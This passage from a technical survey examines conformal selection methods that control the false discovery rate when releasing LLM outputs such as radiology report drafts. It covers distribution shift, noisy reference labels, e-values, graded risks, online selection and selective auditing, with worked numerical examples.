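Better labels are feasible because the procedure needs them only for the reference set. The two radiologists graded more reports than the 500 that Gui and colleagues found sufficient, although the graded reports covered only 97 patients. A stricter criterion would also increase the minimum share of reports that any method must withhold. If 60.6% of reports fail, no method can release more than about 41% of all reports at α = 0.05, however good its ranking.

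### Results on newer models

OPT-13B and LLaMA-2 date from 2022 and 2023, and much of the direct follow-up work uses models from the same generation. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) adapts the framework to questions that arrive one at a time, but tests it on LLaMA-2-13B-chat with TriviaQA and CoQA. *ACS* uses the same datasets and finds more good answers than plain conformal selection while still controlling the FDR. The improvement is clearest when there are only 100 reference cases and the predictor needs a lot of data.

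Studies of newer models mostly use related methods, so their results show how much selection is possible but don't measure the power of Conformal Alignment. Badshah and colleagues tested judges from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families on answers by Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. If a judge's confidence is low, it searches the web and tries again, and it abstains if its confidence is still low. Their method selects verdicts, so it may accept a confident verdict that an answer is wrong, while Conformal Alignment only selects outputs predicted to be good. Their method also replaces p-values and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a bound meant to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below the target with 95% probability. The proof covers thresholds fixed in advance, but the main experiments searched many pairs of thresholds without correcting for the search.

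The measured error stayed at or below the target in all the tests. But at a target of 5%, no judge had more than 21% of its verdicts accepted on any of the four datasets. At 10%, the share accepted on TriviaQA was between 32% and 78%. Web search made a large difference on harder questions, raising the share accepted for one judge from 7% to 82% on one dataset at a target of 20%. Gathering more evidence can therefore be far more useful than abstaining.

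Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on tasks such as question answering and extracting names from text, looking for a fixed confidence threshold that would meet the target with high probability instead of choosing a new cutoff for each batch. At targets of 20% or lower, the best of three versions of this method found such a threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. It found none in many of the others because the base failure rate was far above the target. That rate averaged 44% on TriviaQA, where answers had to match the reference exactly, so correct answers in different words also counted as failures.

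Selection can withhold just as much when it filters parts of an output instead of whole outputs. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) filters individual claims in image descriptions, and it had to withhold more than 80% of all claims to keep unsupported ones below 5%.

In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) also select small units, in this case medical terms that GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Maverick extracted from documents. They rank the terms by the probability the model gave to their words, without training a separate predictor. On drug labels, 2.3% of GPT-4.1's extractions were wrong, so at a target of 5% the method could accept all of them. On 100 radiology reports, 15% to 20% of extractions were wrong, and at the same target the method rejected every extraction from both models.

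With a target error rate of 10%, the method rejected 19.6% of Llama-4-Maverick's extractions and 59.3% of GPT-4.1's. The error rates among accepted extractions were above the target, at 13.0% and 12.4% respectively. The method sets its cutoff where the error rate in the calibration data first meets the target, and unlike Conformal Alignment, it doesn't add an extra failure to the count. The two models were about equally accurate overall, so Shrestha and Kim attribute the gap in rejections to Llama-4-Maverick's confidence scores, which were better at separating right extractions from wrong ones.

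## When does the guarantee fail or say too little?

Gui and colleagues drew their reference and test cases from the same pool and scored them in the same way, so exchangeability held by design. A hospital can't ensure this as easily, because its reference reports come from past scans, its test batch comes from new ones, and some of the reference reports may be wrong.

### New hospitals, new prompts and updated models

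Suppose 5% of the drafts above the cutoff fail at the hospital that supplied the calibration cases. A second hospital adopts the system with the same calibration set, but its radiologists expect more detail, so 15% of drafts with the same predicted scores fail there. The procedure counts failures only in the calibration set, so it still releases these drafts, and the FDR is about 15%. The second hospital cannot detect this from its new scans, which have no reference reports to compare the drafts with.

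An update to the foundation model also breaks exchangeability, because the calibration scores describe the old model's outputs. To recalibrate, the user can run the new model on the existing prompts and score its outputs using the existing references. If experts did the original scoring, they have to score the new outputs too. The reference cases must also stay out of the new model's training data, or the model would do better on them than on new cases.

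A change in the mix of cases is harder to handle when the user has no references from the new population. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, address one form of it, called covariate shift. The mix of prompts changes, but prompts of a given kind fail as often as before. Each case gets a weight w, which is how much more common such prompts are in the test population than in the calibration population. For Conformal Alignment, the weighted p-value is

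p_j = (w_j + total weight of calibration cases with A ≤ c and Â ≥ Â_j) / (w_j + total weight of all calibration cases)

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary p-value. Suppose intensive-care scans make up 20 of 100 calibration cases but 60% of the scans at the new hospital. Each intensive-care case then gets a weight of 3, and every other case gets 0.5. If two failing intensive-care drafts and two other failing drafts outscore a new intensive-care draft, its p-value is (3 + 7)/(3 + 100) = 0.097, about twice the unweighted 5/101 = 0.050.

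Large weights also make the p-values coarser. The smallest p-value an intensive-care draft can get is 3/103 = 0.029, compared with 1/101 = 0.010 without weights. The drafts least represented in the calibration set are therefore the hardest to release.

Weighted p-values can also lack the positive dependence that the usual proof for Benjamini-Hochberg requires, so it is unclear whether the procedure still controls the FDR in finite samples. Jin and Candès instead use auxiliary p-values to compute a separate selection threshold for each test case. Given the unordered pool of the calibration data and case j, the auxiliary p-value of case j is independent of the others, which restores a finite-sample bound.

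The bound assumes that the user knows the weights, but the user usually has to estimate them by comparing unlabelled scans from the two hospitals. *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (Lu, Chi and Zhang, 2026) takes this approach, and its guarantee with estimated weights holds only in large samples. Weights don't help when the radiologists expect more detail, because the same kind of draft then fails more often. That hospital needs its own references. The failures-only p-value would help only if failing drafts still scored as they did before.

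Kotte tested the effect of uncorrected shift by setting confidence thresholds on one dataset and applying them unchanged to another, for example from TriviaQA to another set of open-ended questions. The error rate among released outputs exceeded the 10% target on 14 of 16 transfers. An adaptive version that moves the threshold after each observed error also missed the target on 14, at all seven step sizes tested. The few runs that met the target withheld nearly all outputs.

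These transfers were severe, with an average error on the new datasets between 40% and 84%, so even a perfect ranking would have required withholding at least a third of the outputs. When Kotte split datasets by date or source to imitate gradual drift, the fixed threshold failed in 15 of 25 settings and the adaptive one in 1. Conformal Alignment recomputes its cutoff for each batch, but it counts failures in the old calibration set, so it isn't protected against this kind of shift either.

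On the same 16 transfers, a monitor that released outputs only while it could certify the error rate had no violations. However, it needs feedback on whether each output was right, including those it withheld. Kotte proves that feedback on released outputs alone can't support such a guarantee against arbitrary shift. In the hospital, a radiologist reads the withheld cases anyway, so full feedback means reading the released ones too. The model then saves no work unless an automatic checker can replace the radiologist.

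### Wrong reference labels

The proof also assumes that the calibration labels are correct. If a radiologist's report misses the same enlarged heart as the draft, the draft is wrongly counted as passing. In the earlier example with 99 calibration cases, the procedure withheld the sixth output because fourteen failing cases scored at least as high. If errors in the references had caused four of the fourteen to be labeled as passing, the estimated FDR would have been (10/100) × 11/6 = 0.18 instead of 0.25, and the procedure would have released the output.

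Yu, Wei and Jing (2026) simulated such errors in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, with 1,000 calibration cases and 100 test cases. They used conformal selection with the clipped score and added noise to the calibration outcomes. Noise that raised the outcomes by 0.5 on average significantly inflated the FDR, while noise that lowered them by the same amount severely reduced power. Noise that averaged zero still reduced power by more than 20%.

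Random labeling errors create more false failures than they hide real ones when most high-scoring cases are good. Suppose 95 of 100 high-scoring calibration cases pass, and 4% of all labels are flipped at random. On average, the flips hide 0.2 failures and create 3.8 false ones, so the count rises from 5 to 8.6. Yu and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, symmetric noise leaves the FDR below a sufficiently small target when the calibration set is large. Random errors therefore mostly cause good outputs to be rejected, while a tendency to label bad outputs as passing breaks the guarantee.

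Their correction gives each recorded failure a weight:

weight = P(the case truly fails, given its features) / P(its label is "fail", given its features)

The weighted count then replaces the ordinary one in the FDR estimate. As the calibration set and the test batch grow, the FDR ends up at or below α and power approaches the best that the predicted scores allow, but there is no finite-sample bound.

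The user also has to estimate how often the labels are wrong, usually from a small set of cases that have both ordinary and carefully checked labels. In one simulation, 500 such cases were enough for the corrected method to find more good candidates than the uncorrected one. The theorem requires the weights to be bounded, so it doesn't cover some systematic errors. For example, if radiologists always overlook a certain finding, drafts that omit it never get a "fail" label, so the correction has no such cases to reweight.

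Lu and colleagues face a harder version of the problem. They select predictions of how much a treatment will help a patient, whose true error nobody can observe, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. They therefore calibrate with a proxy for the error and derive the bound

FDR ≤ α + m × (expected share of calibration cases that the proxy puts on the wrong side of the cutoff)

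The factor m makes this bound very weak for large batches. With 500 test cases, keeping the extra term to one percentage point requires a mislabelling rate of 1 in 50,000. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the extra term is 5, which makes the bound useless because the FDR can't exceed 1. Lu and colleagues argue that the term vanishes when the number of calibration cases is much larger than m² log m, which is about 1.5 million for a batch of 500. But more calibration cases wouldn't help with a fixed labelling program such as CheXbert, whose error rate doesn't fall as the dataset grows. The bound is for the worst case, though, and in Lu and colleagues' main simulations the realized FDR stayed close to the target or below it.

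### The average and tonight's batch

Even when every assumption holds, the FDR is an average over all batches, and batches where nothing is selected count as zero. The pure-noise predictor described earlier can therefore meet a 5% target by selecting drafts in only one batch out of ten, even though half the drafts it selects in that batch are bad on average. Those are the only drafts doctors receive.

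The average share of failing outputs among non-empty selections is the FDR divided by the probability of selecting anything. If the hospital releases drafts on only 40% of nights, an FDR of 5% allows an average of 12.5% bad drafts on those nights.

The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, but a hospital will probably label one set and keep using it. Suppose a calibration set has, on average, 5 failing cases above some cutoff. By chance, about one set in eight will have 2 or fewer, which makes the estimated FDR at that cutoff at least 40% too low. A hospital with such a set could release too many bad drafts every night.

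*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* provides an upper limit on the FDP of the actual batch that holds at every p-value threshold at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Under exchangeability, the ranks of test cases among calibration cases have the same joint distribution for any data and any predictor, so one can simulate them by drawing n + m random numbers and ranking the last m among the first n. Repeating this many times shows how many failing outputs could plausibly have p-values below each threshold. Dividing that number by the number of selected outputs gives the limit.

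In a test on drug-target pairs, the limits were consistently above the true FDP and tighter than those of an earlier method. The stronger guarantee requires a higher limit, however. If one expects 5 bad drafts among 100 released, a 90% limit at a single threshold is about 8. Covering all thresholds and the uncertainty of the calibration set raises it further.

### Changing the target after seeing the results

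Because these limits hold at every threshold at once, the user can choose a threshold after seeing the results. The original guarantee requires the user to fix α beforehand. If a hospital gets only a few drafts at α = 0.05 and then tries 0.1 and 0.2 until the selection is large enough, that guarantee no longer applies, because the chosen level depends on the same data as the errors.

The reported level can be misleading if the user adjusts α after seeing the results. In an extreme case, the batch contains one output, the predicted scores are pure noise, and half of all outputs fail. The user raises α until the procedure selects the output, which happens when α reaches the output's p-value. With a large calibration set, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so the user reports an error rate of 25% on average. But the user always releases the output, so the true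 rate is 50%.

Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, let the user choose the level afterward by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence with a limit on its expected value. Here, the e-value e_j of output j must satisfy

E[e_j × F_j] ≤ 1

where F_j is 1 if the output fails and 0 if it passes. Failing outputs can rarely have large e-values, so a large one is evidence that the output is good. The matching version of Benjamini-Hochberg finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(αk), and selects the k outputs with the largest e-values.

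If the procedure selects R outputs, each of them has an e-value of at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most αe_j/m. Adding this up over the selected outputs that fail gives

FDP / α ≤ (1/m) × (sum of e_j × F_j over all test cases)

The right side of the inequality doesn't contain α, and its expected value is at most 1. The guarantee E[FDP/α] ≤ 1 therefore holds even if the user picks α after looking at the data. A hospital whose radiologists can write only 300 of tonight's 500 reports needs at least 200 drafts, so it could look for the selection of at least that size with the lowest estimated FDP.

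This guarantee limits the average ratio of true to reported error, so individual reports can still be misleading. Suppose the hospital reports 5% on half of all nights and 50% on the others. On the nights with a reported 5%, an average of 10% of the drafts could be bad, provided the other nights have no bad drafts. A hospital that needs a statement about tonight's batch should use the simultaneous limits.

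### Errors of different gravity

The same argument works if some errors are worse than others. Bai and Jin replace F_j with a risk L_j between 0 and 1 and require E[e_j × L_j] ≤ 1. Their framework, SCoRE, computes these e-values from the calibration cases and a score that predicts the risk. It can then bound the average risk per released output, which they call the selective deployment risk (SDR):

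SDR = E[(sum of L_j over selected outputs) / max(number of selected outputs, 1)] ≤ α

With a pass-or-fail risk, the expected average risk among released drafts is the false discovery rate (FDR). Suppose instead that a missed collapsed lung has a risk of 1 and an invented minor bone change has a risk of 0.1. At α = 0.05, 100 released drafts could contain 5 missed collapsed lungs or 50 invented bone changes. Whether those are equally bad is a medical judgement that someone has to make before calibration.

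SCoRE can instead limit the expected total risk of a batch to αm, where m is the number of drafts in the batch. For 500 drafts at α = 0.01, the limit is 5, whether the hospital releases 400 of them or 20. This suits a hospital that sets a fixed limit on total harm, but if it releases only a few drafts, most of them could be risky.

Bai and Jin applied SCoRE to drug discovery, health predictions and language models. In the drug data, where the risk was the cost of pursuing an inactive compound, the average cost per selected compound stayed below the target. Users of SCoRE can't change α afterward, because its e-values depend on a level fixed in advance. Zhu and Simeone extend their own method to graded risks for users who also want to change α afterward.

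### Outputs that arrive one at a time

Conformal Alignment processes a whole batch, but many services have to answer each request as it comes. Rerunning the procedure after every arrival can disqualify an output it has already released. For example, at α = 0.1, the procedure releases the first draft if it has a p-value of 0.1. If the second draft then has a p-value of 0.2, neither qualifies, although a doctor may already have acted on the first.

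*Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* describes a method that may release a withheld output later but never withdraws a released one. It assigns every output a weight in advance, and the weights add up to at most 1. An output's limit is α times its weight times k, where k is the largest number such that at least k outputs so far are within their limits. The method releases the outputs that are within their limits. New arrivals can raise k but never lower it, so a released output stays within its limit. The FDR stays at or below α at every step if the cases are exchangeable.

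The method's drawback is that it delays the release of outputs. With equal weights over a stream of 500 outputs and α = 0.05, the first output needs a p-value of at most 0.0001 for immediate release. Without randomization, that requires at least 9,999 calibration cases. In tests within the Conformal Alignment framework, the method controlled the FDR at every step examined and found more good answers than an online Bonferroni correction, though Bonferroni is a weak competitor. On recruitment data, the method's power after 200 candidates was about 0.8, compared with about 0.1 for Bonferroni.

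Feedback can make online selection less cautious. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) builds on methods that treat α as a budget. Each test subtracts its p-value threshold from the budget, and each release adds to it. If feedback later shows that an output was good, the method adds that output's threshold back. Suppose the hospital has released 10 drafts at α = 0.05, which gives a budget of 0.5, and has used 0.45. If radiologists confirm that 8 of the drafts were good, and the thresholds for those 8 add up to 0.12, the remaining budget rises from 0.05 to 0.17.

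The feedback may arrive late or cover only the released outputs. For conformal p-values, the method controls the marginal FDR instead of the FDR.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) does not assume exchangeability. Its basic method sends outputs with confidence scores below a moving threshold to an expert and spot-checks a random share of the rest. The threshold rises sharply when a spot check finds an error and falls slightly when a routine review finds one. The spot checks replace the full feedback that Kotte's monitor needs.

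The method limits the share of all the model's errors that no expert reviews, not the share of unreviewed drafts that are bad. If 400 of 1,000 drafts are bad, a 5% target allows 20 of them to go unreviewed. If only 100 drafts go unreviewed in total, 20% of those would be bad.

The guarantee is also slow to take effect. With a 5% spot-check rate and a threshold step size of 0.1, the gap between the actual rate and the target is at most 30 divided by the expected number of errors. A guaranteed gap of at most one percentage point therefore requires 3,000 expected errors, or 300 nights at ten bad drafts a night.
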